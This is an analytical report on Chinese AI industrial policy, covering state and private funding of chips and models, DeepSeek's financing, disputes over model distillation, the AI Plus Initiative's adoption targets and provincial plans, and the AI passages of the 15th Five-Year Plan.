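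The study's comparison of government and private funds is more informative than the total. Government funds invested across more of the country and chose companies that looked weaker beforehand. These companies still grew well afterward, and private investors often invested in them later. This may be because local officials know about good companies that distant investors overlook. Private investors might also expect a company with a state shareholder to win more contracts, which would make the investment profitable without improving the technology. The study can't fully separate these explanations or show how the same companies would have done without state money.

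### How support differs from chips to applications

*Full Stack*, a RAND study published in June 2025, examines Chinese policy for each layer of the AI industry. Its lead author, Kyle Chan, writes in his summary, *China's AI industrial policy* (Chan 2025), that China is developing its own alternatives to foreign products at every layer, mainly because American sanctions could cut off the supply. MERICS (2025) found that the state gives the most support to chips, leaves software frameworks to big technology companies and gives less direct support to models and applications.

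| Layer | Main support from the state | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large investment funds, help for equipment makers, local quotas for Chinese chips | Huawei, SMIC and other chip companies |
| Computing | Subsidised capacity and a national computing network | Local governments, telecoms and cloud companies |
| Software frameworks | Little direct funding | Large companies, such as Baidu with PaddlePaddle and Huawei with MindSpore |
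| Models | State-backed laboratories, help with customers' costs | Mostly private developers |
| Applications | Public contracts, test sites and data | Private companies in many industries |

The state-backed laboratories include the Shanghai AI Lab, which does basic research, trains people and helps write industry standards. Chan found that the applications planners care most about are "hard tech", such as robots and factory automation. The laboratories and universities probably also help private developers by training researchers the companies later hire.

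China is weakest in chips, which get the most state support, and closest to the United States in models, which get much less. This makes it hard to credit direct support with the success of Chinese models. The money spent on chips may not have been wasted, since chipmaking is much harder to break into than model development and private investors might have stayed away without the state.

Chan, Smith and colleagues reach a similar judgement in *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, the opening of the same RAND study. They attribute most of the industry's growth to innovation at private companies and think state support made those companies more competitive, but they call the allocation of AI chips inefficient. They also write that, because computing power is scarce, Chinese companies face a choice between having engineers adapt models to Huawei's chips, which prepares for future sanctions,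 and having them improve this year's models.

### DeepSeek before and after January 2025

DeepSeek is the best example of a leading company that grew with little direction from the state. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, and for a long time refused outside capital, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). That ruled out state funds as well as private investors. Public records show no large state investment or contract before DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but they aren't conclusive because DeepSeek is private and doesn't have to publish its accounts. It did benefit from general state spending, such as funding for the universities that trained its engineers.

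Official recognition came quickly. On 20 January 2025, the day of R1's release, Liang attended Premier Li Qiang's meeting with experts and business leaders. In February he attended President Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs. Local governments began to install DeepSeek's models, including in some of the underused computing centres built in 2023 and 2024.

DeepSeek took outside investment later, mainly because of the cost of computing. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the company had dropped its policy against outside capital to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits. A luggage maker disclosed in a stock exchange filing that a fund in which it held a small share had paid 2.9 billion yuan for about 0.83 percent of DeepSeek. That price implies a value of about 351 billion yuan for the whole company.

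The main reported investors in that first round were Liang himself, Tencent, NetEase, JD.com and companies linked to the battery maker CATL. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund was also reportedly in talks to join. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports that in October DeepSeek raised its target for a further round from 50 billion to around 100 billion yuan, and that it is building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part in that round.

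The national fund is small next to these sums. Cao (2025) reported in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* that it started in January 2025 under the industry and finance ministries, with 60 billion yuan for early-stage projects. DeepSeek sought more than that in a single round. At the June valuation, a sixth of the fund's capital would have bought less than 3 percent of the company. Liang has also kept control of DeepSeek. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors he was still committed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

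Even a small government stake can matter. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues in The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* that the state wants to coordinate DeepSeek's products with the rest of the Chinese supply chain. The national fund's capital came from the third phase of the state's chip fund, and both are meant to promote self-sufficiency. DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei on its V4 models, which reportedly run on Huawei's Ascend chips. If other developers then optimise their software for those chips, Huawei sells more of them. But the companies began working together before the reported investment talks, and a company that can't buy enough Nvidia chips has its own reasons to work with Huawei.

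### How Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot pay for their models

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, which had no hedge fund behind them, took outside money much earlier. Alibaba has reportedly invested in all three. Zhang notes that Alibaba paid for some of its investments in AI companies partly with credits for its cloud service, which gave the developers computing power and Alibaba customers who would find it hard to leave. Google and Microsoft have made similar deals with American developers.

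Zhipu also raised money from local governments. In March 2025 it raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors including city-owned funds in Hangzhou, and it soon added money from state-owned investors in Zhuhai and Chengdu. Kong and Li describe Zhipu's models as competitive in Chinese and mention trials with government customers. Cities are attracted to a famous company that might open a local office and hire people there.

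Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's technology-focused STAR Market. A listing reduces a company's dependence on any one investor, but in mainland China it also gives regulators a say in whether and when the company can raise money.

Private capital is much larger than the state's dedicated AI fund at this layer. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan (2026) put Alibaba's planned AI investment at more than $53 billion over three years, over six times the national fund's starting capital. State money also reaches model developers through other routes. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* counts 7.7 trillion yuan of commitments to guidance funds of all kinds over two decades, though only part of that is for AI, and it may not all have been spent.

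### When companies follow a plan and when they ignore it

DiPippo and colleagues at RAND found that companies have an incentive to show they are aligned with strategic sectors and Party guidance, because this gets them resources. They warn that the system can reward political positioning over commercial performance. The platform programme built in this incentive by requiring applicants to pick a field linked to the 2017 plan's key tasks and explain how their work would serve the public. A company could meet these requirements by describing an existing product in official language.

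Model vouchers encourage AI developers to align with state plans in practice. Many cities and provinces began issuing the vouchers in 2024 to help smaller businesses pay for AI services. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) explains that businesses can spend them only on models registered with the internet regulator, the CAC. A developer that wants customers who pay with vouchers therefore has to accept the regulator's conditions, whatever it says in its announcements.

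Companies tend to ignore planners when obeying would damage their main product. Commercial developers built language models while the government's research programme favoured brain-like networks. Some companies met chip quotas by keeping Chinese chips in backup roles. DeepSeek turned down outside capital for years while state funds were looking for AI companies to invest in. It could do so because it had High-Flyer's money and its models needed less computing than its rivals'.

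DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI may be another case, depending on what planners want. Chan argues that planners are not trying to win a race to AGI and care more about using AI to raise productivity. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues instead that the state pursues frontier research and wide adoption together, citing AGI initiatives that Beijing and several provinces have run since 2020. The two views are partly compatible, because a city can fund AGI research while the national targets are about adoption. Either way, Liang's goal seems to be his own, since DeepSeek held it before taking outside investment and kept it afterwards.

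The state will probably have more influence over DeepSeek as the company's computing costs rise. A company that needs 100 billion yuan, scarce chips and a stock market listing has more to lose from a dispute with regulators than one funded by its founder's hedge fund.

### Why open-weight models suit both companies and planners

Many Chinese developers give up revenue by releasing their best models with open weights. Chan notes that American companies, which mostly sell access to closed models, earn far more from direct use. But Chinese developers were less well known abroad and short of computing power. An open-weight model can win users who would not have paid, and those users can run it on their own machines.

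The strategy has brought in many users. Chinese models lead in downloads, and according to Chan, they are now also the basis for more new versions than American models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chen and Li report that by early September 2026, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly use for 19 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care a lot about price, so its figures overstate China's share of overall AI use.

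Open-source models also benefit planners. Chinese factories and hospitals can adapt a free model without sending data to a foreign company. Foreign governments can't easily take back a model that people have already downloaded, which matters to officials who worry about sanctions. Chan's summary of *Full Stack* describes open source as a key strategy for policymakers and companies because it helps them build a developer community around Chinese technology instead of American platforms. Models optimised for Huawei's chips could also help sell those chips abroad.

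This agreement between companies and planners may not last. The country still benefits when a competitor uses a model for free, but the developer has to recover the cost of training it. Shareholders in Zhipu and MiniMax, and DeepSeek's new investors, may want more closed products. If a developer closed its best model, planners would have to decide whether open release was worth paying for.

### Distillation as a rival explanation

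American officials say Chinese developers caught up largely by distillation, in which a weaker "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused the six companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". If the officials are right, neither state plans nor Chinese research explains most of China's progress.

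Distillation is common around the world and not illegal in itself. The dispute is about distilling closed models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and American companies have described distillation campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was running them.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, had spread from academic experiments to industry. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and put together 10,750 training examples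 in two languages, which they used to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation is attractive because an answer that is expensive to produce can be reused many times. The same researchers warned that relying too much on it could discourage original work.

The review shows that distillation is widespread in China, but it doesn't measure how much of the progress came from it. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

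China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the day after the US agencies made it. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. Chen and Li wrote in the state-run Global Times that the US advisory gave no evidence. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible. They defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, without committing to anything specific.

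The ministry had also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, so borrowing does go both ways. But this only partly answers the American complaint, because building on a model whose owner published it for others to use is different from collecting answers from a closed model against its owner's terms.

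There are good reasons to doubt that distillation is the main cause. Chan told Congress that the campaigns were serious and that the United States should prevent them, but that they could improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to new methods in Chinese companies' published papers, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which other developers have adopted. The policy comparison *China's AI Policies* adds that, according to American companies' own figures, DeepSeek had very modest access to the models it supposedly copied. This evidence favours DeepSeek but doesn't clear the other five companies.

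Distillation could still explain part of the short gap with American models. It lets a follower learn from a new model soon after release, which saves work on problems others have already solved. It can't by itself make the follower a leader, and it doesn't remove the need for chips. If American companies manage to block distillation, the gap should widen, noticeably if Washington is right and only a little if the Chinese insiders are. New export controls will make this hard to judge, since they could also widen the gap.

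Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, though the documents contain no instruction to distil American models. A small model that can inspect parts on a factory line is useful to planners even if it is far behind the best American system.

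## The AI Plus Initiative and its adoption targets

Chinese planners' interest in small, cheap AI models for factories fits their main policy on using AI, the AI Plus Initiative. The government announced the initiative in 2024 and set out the details in August 2025, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The document is a set of "opinions", a kind of sectoral plan addressed to provinces and ministries. The NDRC coordinates the work, and each province is supposed to adapt the policy to local conditions.

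### Six fields and eight kinds of support

The State Council named six fields in which it wants AI to spread:

| Field | Examples |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large models for research, shared scientific datasets |
| Industry | AI in design, production and services; farm drones and robots |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, help with diagnosis, care for older people |
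| Governance | Government services, disaster warnings, policing, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries, a central role for the United Nations |

The governance field also includes "AI-enabled cyberspace governance". Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* interprets this as probably meaning more effective online censorship.

The eight kinds of support cover models, data, computing power, application testing, open-source software, training, funding and law, and *anquan*, which here includes risks such as hallucinations. Some measures are quite specific, such as asking universities to consider giving students course credit for contributing to open-source projects. The State Council also asked for rules that tolerate failed trials, which could matter to managers of state-owned companies who would otherwise avoid experiments.

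Under the initiative, AI should be broadly and deeply integrated with the six fields by 2027, and the "intelligent economy" should be a major source of growth by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of intelligent economy and society. The only numerical goals are adoption rates of 70 percent for 2027 and 90 percent for 2030.

### What the 70 and 90 percent targets cover

The English translation by Georgetown's CSET gives the 2027 target as a "penetration rate of new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" above 70 percent. For 2030 it uses "adoption rate" instead, although the Chinese term is 普及率 in both places. The Chinese text for 2027 is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率超70%, and only the number changes for 2030. The translation also omits 等应用 ("and other such applications"), a phrase that makes the target broader and vaguer.

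A terminal is a device that people use directly. The State Council's examples include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. The percentages therefore describe how widely a loosely defined group of devices and software has spread, not shares of the economy. There is no numerical target for integrating AI with the six fields.

Many accounts combine the two goals or add a unit that the State Council did not give. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, reported a target of more than 70 percent adoption in the six fields. Digital Watch, in *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption*, gave the target as 70 percent of the population, or nearly a billion people. Geopolitechs, in *China releases AI Plus policy*, similarly expected AI products to become daily necessities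 for over 70 percent of people in China. China Electronics News (2025) kept closer to the original but called the 70 percent an "optimistic estimate", which sounds more like a forecast than a target.

The State Council did not say whether the 70 percent refers to people, households, companies or devices. Australia's United States Studies Centre pointed out that there was no guidance on how to measure it.

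### How the result depends on what one counts

Official adoption figures for mid-2026 differ widely depending on what they measure. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that over half of people in China used generative AI by the end of June. But *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that only 10.6 percent of larger manufacturers used large AI models in the first half of the year.

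Official figures for devices cover only the number of units. More than 100 million intelligent terminals, including AI phones and computers, shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). If all of these had AI functions and went to Chinese buyers, and those buyers bought 150 million devices in total in the same period, AI devices would make up 67 percent of sales. But if people in China had 1.4 billion devices in use, the new ones would be only about 7 percent of them. At that rate of sales, AI devices would take about five years to reach 70 percent of those in use.

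If half the population used AI, and each user relied on it for one task in ten, AI would help with 5 percent of all tasks.

| Unit | Adoption in mid-2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New devices sold | 67% | Official shipments, assumed total sales |
| People | over 50% | Official count |
| Larger manufacturers using any AI | over 30% | Official count |
| Larger manufacturers using large models | 10.6% | Official count |
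| Devices in use | 7%, plus those sold earlier | Official shipments, assumed total in use |
| Tasks | 5% | Assumed use |

China could thus be close to the 2027 target or far from it, depending on the measure. Even a count of users depends on which uses are included. People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026) reports that 76 percent of users ask AI questions, while 32.5 percent, or about 230 million people, use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides. That is roughly a sixth of the population. The 700 million figure also doesn't measure how widely agents are used, because asking a chatbot a question isn't the same as using an agent.

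### Official measures and progress

Officials don't seem to have published any figure for the 70 percent target itself. Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 suggests local governments don't have one either. It gives 2025 baselines for nine of its 13 indicators, but only a dash for the adoption of terminals and agents. The city promises a system for monitoring key AI indicators in line with national arrangements, so a common definition may follow.

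The government does publish an adoption rate for manufacturers. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that over 30 percent of manufacturers with annual turnover of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI by the end of 2025, Xinhua reported. The ministry's chief engineer gave the same figure for the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). On 2 December another ministry official also said that adoption had passed 30 percent, Xinhua reported. Because "over 30 percent" is a minimum, these statements can't show whether adoption grew during the year.

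Ma and Wang cite a more precise figure from a research centre under the ministry, which put AI adoption in manufacturing's "key scenarios" at 34.2 percent in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 percentage points from the year before. In October the statistics bureau said this rate had passed one third among larger manufacturers, according to Yicai's *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (2026). Neither article defines a key scenario, so a factory might count as an adopter if it uses AI in a single step, such as checking parts for defects.

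If both of the centre's figures are shares of companies, more than two-thirds of the manufacturers that have adopted AI don't use large models. They probably use older kinds of AI, such as cameras that detect faulty parts. These systems can be very useful, but many factories had them before the AI Plus Initiative, so their use is weak evidence that the policy is working.

Adoption by people has grown much faster. The National Data Administration put the number of generative AI users at about 250 million at the end of 2024, or about 18 percent of the population. If its count is comparable with the later one, China gained about 25 million users a month over the next year and a half. At that pace, 70 percent of the population would be using generative AI by mid-2027. If manufacturing's key-scenario rate kept growing by 5.5 percentage points a year, it would reach about 42 percent at the end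 of 2027 and 59 percent at the end of 2030. Either trend could change, but the government could easily meet the 2027 target if it counts people and would almost certainly miss it if it counts manufacturers.

Figures for smart factories also suggest that adoption is widespread but mostly basic. By mid-2026 China had more than 56,000 smart factories at the basic level, over 9,000 at the advanced level, more than 500 at the "excellence" level and 15 at the top "leading" level, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026).

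### The plans for manufacturing, energy and education

Ministries have turned the initiative into plans for their own sectors. The most detailed of these is MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the ministry issued with seven other bodies. Its goals for 2027 are:

- deep use of three to five general-purpose large models in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
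- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI for other companies to copy
- 1,000 benchmark companies, and two or three companies with global influence over the industry.

These goals are easier to check than the national adoption rate, but most of them depend heavily on the ministry's choices. It can meet the goal of 1,000 benchmark companies by selecting that many, and it decides which agents are "high-level" and which datasets are "high-quality". Meeting the goals would show that good examples exist, but not how many other factories had followed them.

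Some less prominent measures may help more with that. MIIT plans to send teams of experts to factories and industrial parks, assess how ready companies are for AI, and develop firms that adapt models for manufacturers. It also encourages local governments to offer vouchers for computing and AI models. Small companies that can't hire AI engineers probably need this help more than they need a list of exemplary factories.

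The energy plan is similar. In the National Development and Reform Commission and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), the goals for 2027 include at least five specialised large models for industries such as power grids and coal, at least ten demonstration projects, 100 typical uses and 100 technical standards. The goal for 2030 is for China's AI for energy to be generally at a world-leading level. That goal has no number, and "world-leading" is open to wide interpretation, as it was in the 2017 AI plan.

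The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) sets few numerical targets. It calls for AI education at every stage of schooling by 2030 and for "systemic transformation" of teaching, research and school governance. It doesn't specify what percentage of lessons or teachers should involve AI. This makes success hard to judge, but it also means schools don't have to buy software to meet a quota.

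### What provinces copied and what they changed

The provinces have followed the national framework fairly closely. *China’s 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (People's Daily, 2026) counted more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the 31 provincial five-year plan outlines. Eighteen of the outlines include plans for the same six fields as the State Council's opinions.

Fujian, on the south-east coast, copied the most. Its November 2025 measures repeat the six fields and both the 70 and 90 percent targets, according to GMT8 Press' *Fujian* (2025). Its plans for data reflect local industry more, and include datasets for maritime affairs.

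Chongqing, a very large city in the south-west, first raised the target in an action plan of December 2025, which aimed for more than 70 percent adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and more than 80 percent by 2027. No baseline had been published, so it was unclear how far away the national target was. The city's later plan returns to the national figure of 90 percent for 2030.

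The later plan labels the adoption target anticipatory, which supports the view that national AI adoption goals are also anticipatory. The plan's only two binding indicators concern illegal content in training data and whether model outputs are acceptable.

Chongqing's choice of industries better reflects local conditions. The city makes a lot of cars, and its plan calls for vehicle chips, driving software and shared data on car batteries. The plan also covers smart home appliances, drones and the problems of running a huge city, such as traffic jams and ageing pipes. But Chongqing also wants robot industry clusters in 14 of its districts and development zones, which is hard to reconcile with the NDRC's warnings against duplication.

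The plan would also raise the number of high-quality datasets from 85 to 5,000 by 2030. MIIT is aiming for 100 industrial datasets for the whole country by 2027, and the small region of Ningxia is aiming for just over 80. These numbers can't refer to datasets of similar size or quality. A district that needs to report more datasets could divide a large one into parts.

Shanghai turned the goal of spreading AI devices into a production target. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025) sets targets of at least 10 million AI computers, 10 million AI phones and 10 million other new AI devices by 2027. It also aims for the whole device industry to exceed 300 billion yuan. Production targets suit a city with a large electronics industry, but a Shanghai-made phone sold abroad would help that industry without raising adoption in China.

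Some local plans are older than the national one, which gave these places common terms for work they had already begun. Shanghai's plan for AI in manufacturing, which aims for 3,000 manufacturers to use AI within three years, came out ten days before the date on the State Council's opinions. Guangdong's first list of AI Plus uses came out in April 2025. It covers manufacturing, education, healthcare and safety, and puts electronics first among the manufacturing uses.

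Other provinces have more limited aims. *The Implementation Plan for Implementing the State Council's "Artificial Intelligence+" Action* (2025), from the Hunan Provincial People's Government, focuses on manufacturing and culture and aims for about 50 specialised models and 200 typical uses by 2027. Henan wants AI guides and immersive displays at its tourist sites. Anhui, which is strong in electric cars, plans a large model for connected vehicles.

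Provincial officials can't measure their progress towards the national target of 70 percent because it hasn't been defined, but they can still compete on rankings. The research centre under MIIT ranks provinces on AI adoption in manufacturing, and Ma and Wang report that Anhui came fifth in key scenarios and seventh in the use of large models.

### What makes adoption difficult

In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, describes strict requirements for data and reliability, varied production settings, and cost as bigger obstacles in manufacturing than weak AI models. These problems are connected, because a software supplier can't spread the cost of one system over many customers if every factory needs its own data and adjustments.

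Preparing a factory to use AI can take a lot of work. According to Xinhua's *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), a team of 80 people at a washing machine parts factory in Qingdao spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings so that an AI system could learn from them. The factory's manager said that the system shortened development for new orders by about a week and saved more than 3 million yuan a year. Even at a modest 100,000 yuan per person, the preparation would have cost 8 million yuan, more than two and a half years of savings. It may still have been a good investment, but most small factories couldn't assign 80 people to this work.

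Reliability is a particular problem for large models because a mistake that looks plausible can ruin a batch of products or injure someone. CAICT's *工业智能创新发展报告（2026年）* (2026) describes industrial settings as having little tolerance for error. It proposes combining AI models with agents and "digital twins", which are detailed simulations of machines or production lines. A factory could then test an agent's decision in the simulation before carrying it out. CAICT hopes such systems will take shape within three to five years (2029 to 2031), after the 2027 deadline.

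The state-owned companies that planners want to lead adoption may not be ready either. Trivium China cites a 2022 survey in which only 4.5 percent of executives at these companies said digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60 percent said their companies were still at an early stage. Conditions have probably improved since then. Ma and Wang report that almost 70 percent of companies had digitised production by mid-2026. But a company's digital records can still be too incomplete or inconsistent for AI to use.

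Adopting AI widely would also be expensive. Guangdong wants to use it in every industry, and the Peking University economist Su Jian argues that this will first require massive investment in infrastructure and products, according to China Policy's *how major provinces are deploying AI, robotics and low-altitude economies in 2026*.

### Whether wide adoption matters more than leading at the frontier

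The economic case for concentrating on adoption is strong. China's working-age population is shrinking, and Trivium China expects the share of people over 60 to rise from about 22 percent to 32.5 percent by 2035. To keep its economy growing, China needs more output from each worker. An older model that millions of companies use could raise productivity more than a better one that few can afford or adapt.

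Like Chan, Trivium concludes that national policy puts adoption ahead of AGI. The State Council's opinions don't mention AGI, but the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan outline called for exploring ways to develop it, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding agrees that adoption is important but doubts that China's approach will achieve it. He argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is much better at developing new technologies than at spreading them through its economy. A general-purpose technology has to reach small and medium-sized businesses in many industries, and Ding thinks market demand spreads it faster than central planning does. He also thinks China trains top researchers well but lacks strong institutions for training ordinary engineers. Trivium China partly agrees,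 but expects consumers to adopt AI quickly because they already use digital platforms and payments so widely. The figures for 2026 fit both views, since adoption by individuals is far ahead of the use of large models in factories.

Targets could make this worse by rewarding adoption in name only. A phone maker can add an AI assistant that buyers ignore, and a factory can install a chatbot to qualify for a subsidy. Government researchers have complained that companies overuse the "AI terminal" label. But we have little direct evidence of how common nominal adoption is, because nobody seems to have checked whether a broad sample of adopters still uses their systems.

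Some of the gains are real. The International Labour Organization reported in September that production efficiency at some Chinese manufacturers had risen by 20 to 30 percent after they adopted AI, according to Xinhua. The robot maker JAKA says its system at a car headlight factory cut the time to handle each bin of parts from 105 seconds to 28, Xinhua reported. These cases show what AI can do in a suitable factory, but the average gain is probably smaller because companies and officials have reasons to publicise successes.

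Planners therefore have good reasons to promote the use of AI, but the 70 percent target is a poor measure of whether they are succeeding. The easiest way to meet it is through phones, which do little for the factories and small businesses where Ding expects the most difficulty. The target's vagueness limits its harm, because officials can't force companies to meet a number that nobody has defined. A precise definition would put more pressure on companies to adopt AI for show, unless it measured something harder to fake, such as whether a company still used a system after a year and how many hours of work it saved.

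Growth figures won't soon show how far companies have adopted AI. Yang expects AI's contribution to China's economic growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure in the short term. GDP could therefore rise because provinces are building data centres, even if the companies meant to use them have changed very little.

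## The 15th Five-Year Plan and what state plans say about AI safety

The AI Plus Initiative became part of China's highest-ranking plan in March 2026, when the legislature approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan. The outline gives AI much more space than the 14th did and includes a passage on managing AI's risks, which the 14th covered in a few words.

### From a research field to the whole economy

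In the 14th outline, for 2021–2025, planners treated AI mainly as a field of research. In CSET's translation, AI is listed first among seven areas of cutting-edge science, ahead of quantum information and brain research, with goals such as specialised chips and open-source software for deep learning. It is also sixth in a list of seven digital industries. Another table describes ten uses of digital technology, from smart farms to smart homes, without mentioning AI by name.

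AI is the main subject, or close to it, of three chapters in the 15th outline. They cover the supply of computing power, algorithms and data; the use of AI across the economy; and the rules for data and AI. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo calls AI the "organizing logic" of a broad industrial transformation. Many of the outline's phrases about AI come almost word for word from the State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI safety policy.

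The plan still includes research in a box on frontier science, which calls for better AI chips, new model designs and work on interpretability, which means finding out how a model reaches its answers. Interpretability could help developers notice a dangerous model before it does harm, but the plan lists it with other key algorithms and gives no safety reason for including it.

Published counts of AI mentions in the outline differ. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, counts 52 in the 15th outline and six in the 14th. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* counts 30 in the 15th. Neither source explains its method, but the difference may come from whether the count includes the boxes that list projects alongside the main text. In EUCLERA's translation, the part on digital development alone mentions AI more than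 40 times, almost half of them in a single box on the AI Plus Initiative.

Chorzempa's count of six mentions in the 14th outline may leave out its tables, because CSET's translation has at least nine with tables included. If he counted tables in the 15th outline but not the 14th, mentions rose at most about sixfold, not ninefold. That is still a large increase for a document that also covers subjects such as grain and hospitals.

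### What "general AI" means in the outline

The outline calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. The drafters set no date and chose no method, and they don't seem to be relying only on ever larger language models. In the same passage, they call for work on AI agents, robots and swarm intelligence, and for general-purpose and industry-specific models to be developed together.

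The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. Its first two characters, *tongyong*, mean "general-purpose" or "in common use", and Chinese writers use the same word for general-purpose models and processors. Johanna Costigan argues in the DigiChina collection that "general" here refers to the tool's uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise human-like intelligence. By her reading, a model that could schedule a factory, summarise medical records and check contracts might qualify even if it couldn't replace the people who do those jobs. The 14th outline gives this reading some support because it called for an open platform for the "generalization and industrialization of AI", which concerns where people use the technology.

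But 通用人工智能 is also the usual Chinese translation of AGI, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, means something close to the American idea when he says he wants to build it. The 15th outline's box on frontier science also includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", which sounds more like an artificial mind than versatile office software. It is unclear from the wording alone whether planners want AGI.

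Officials' other choices are better evidence. They have set targets for adoption and computing capacity but none for general AI, and the premier's annual work report for 2026 doesn't mention it. Costigan concludes that officials consider general AI worth pursuing over several years but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

The passage attaches no safety condition to this research. It does call for a system to evaluate what models can do, which could in principle detect dangerous abilities. However, the State Council included a similar line in its AI Plus opinions and said the purpose was to improve the models.

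### Jobs

Several parts of the outline cover AI's effect on employment. Planners promise to respond to the impact of AI and other new technologies on jobs, improve the early warning system for unemployment and prevent large-scale job losses. They plan more retraining, including 200 practical training bases for vocational students in fields such as chips, AI and drones. They also expect AI to create jobs, and want to use robots for dangerous work and in industries that are short of workers.

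Officials worried about AI's effect on jobs well before chatbots. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) told them to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. It also promised retraining for people in simple, repetitive jobs. The AI Plus opinions added assessments of employment risks and called for steering innovation towards fields likely to create jobs. Early in 2026 the government announced that it was preparing a separate policy document on AI and employment, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

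The 15th outline sets an anticipatory target of keeping surveyed urban unemployment below 5.5 percent, the same as in the 14th. This target is a poor measure of AI's effect on workers, because officials could meet it even if AI eliminated most entry-level jobs in a few professions. It also doesn't show how many people move to worse-paid work.

The outline also calls for a better mechanism to evaluate how major policies and projects affect employment, a less noticed promise that may be more useful. If officials applied it to the AI Plus Initiative, then before subsidising factory robots, a province would have to estimate how many workers they would replace. That would put the employment goal in direct conflict with the adoption targets, and the outline has no rule for deciding which should take priority.

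### Military use

Counts of the word "AI" miss the outline's military plans because the two chapters on defence use "intelligent" and "intelligentization" instead. In Chinese military writing, these terms cover the use of AI and autonomous systems. The armed forces are to "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and ways to counter them. They are also to make more use of data and build an "intelligent military system".

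The outline connects this work to civilian technology. It calls for making it easier for the armed forces to adopt frontier research from civilian laboratories, and for compatible military and civilian standards. Even the entry on commercial spaceflight includes "active space defense" and intelligent control of swarms. The 2017 plan was more explicit about what the military wanted from AI, listing support for command decisions, war-gaming and defence equipment. It also called for technology to move in both directions, with military AI put to civilian use.

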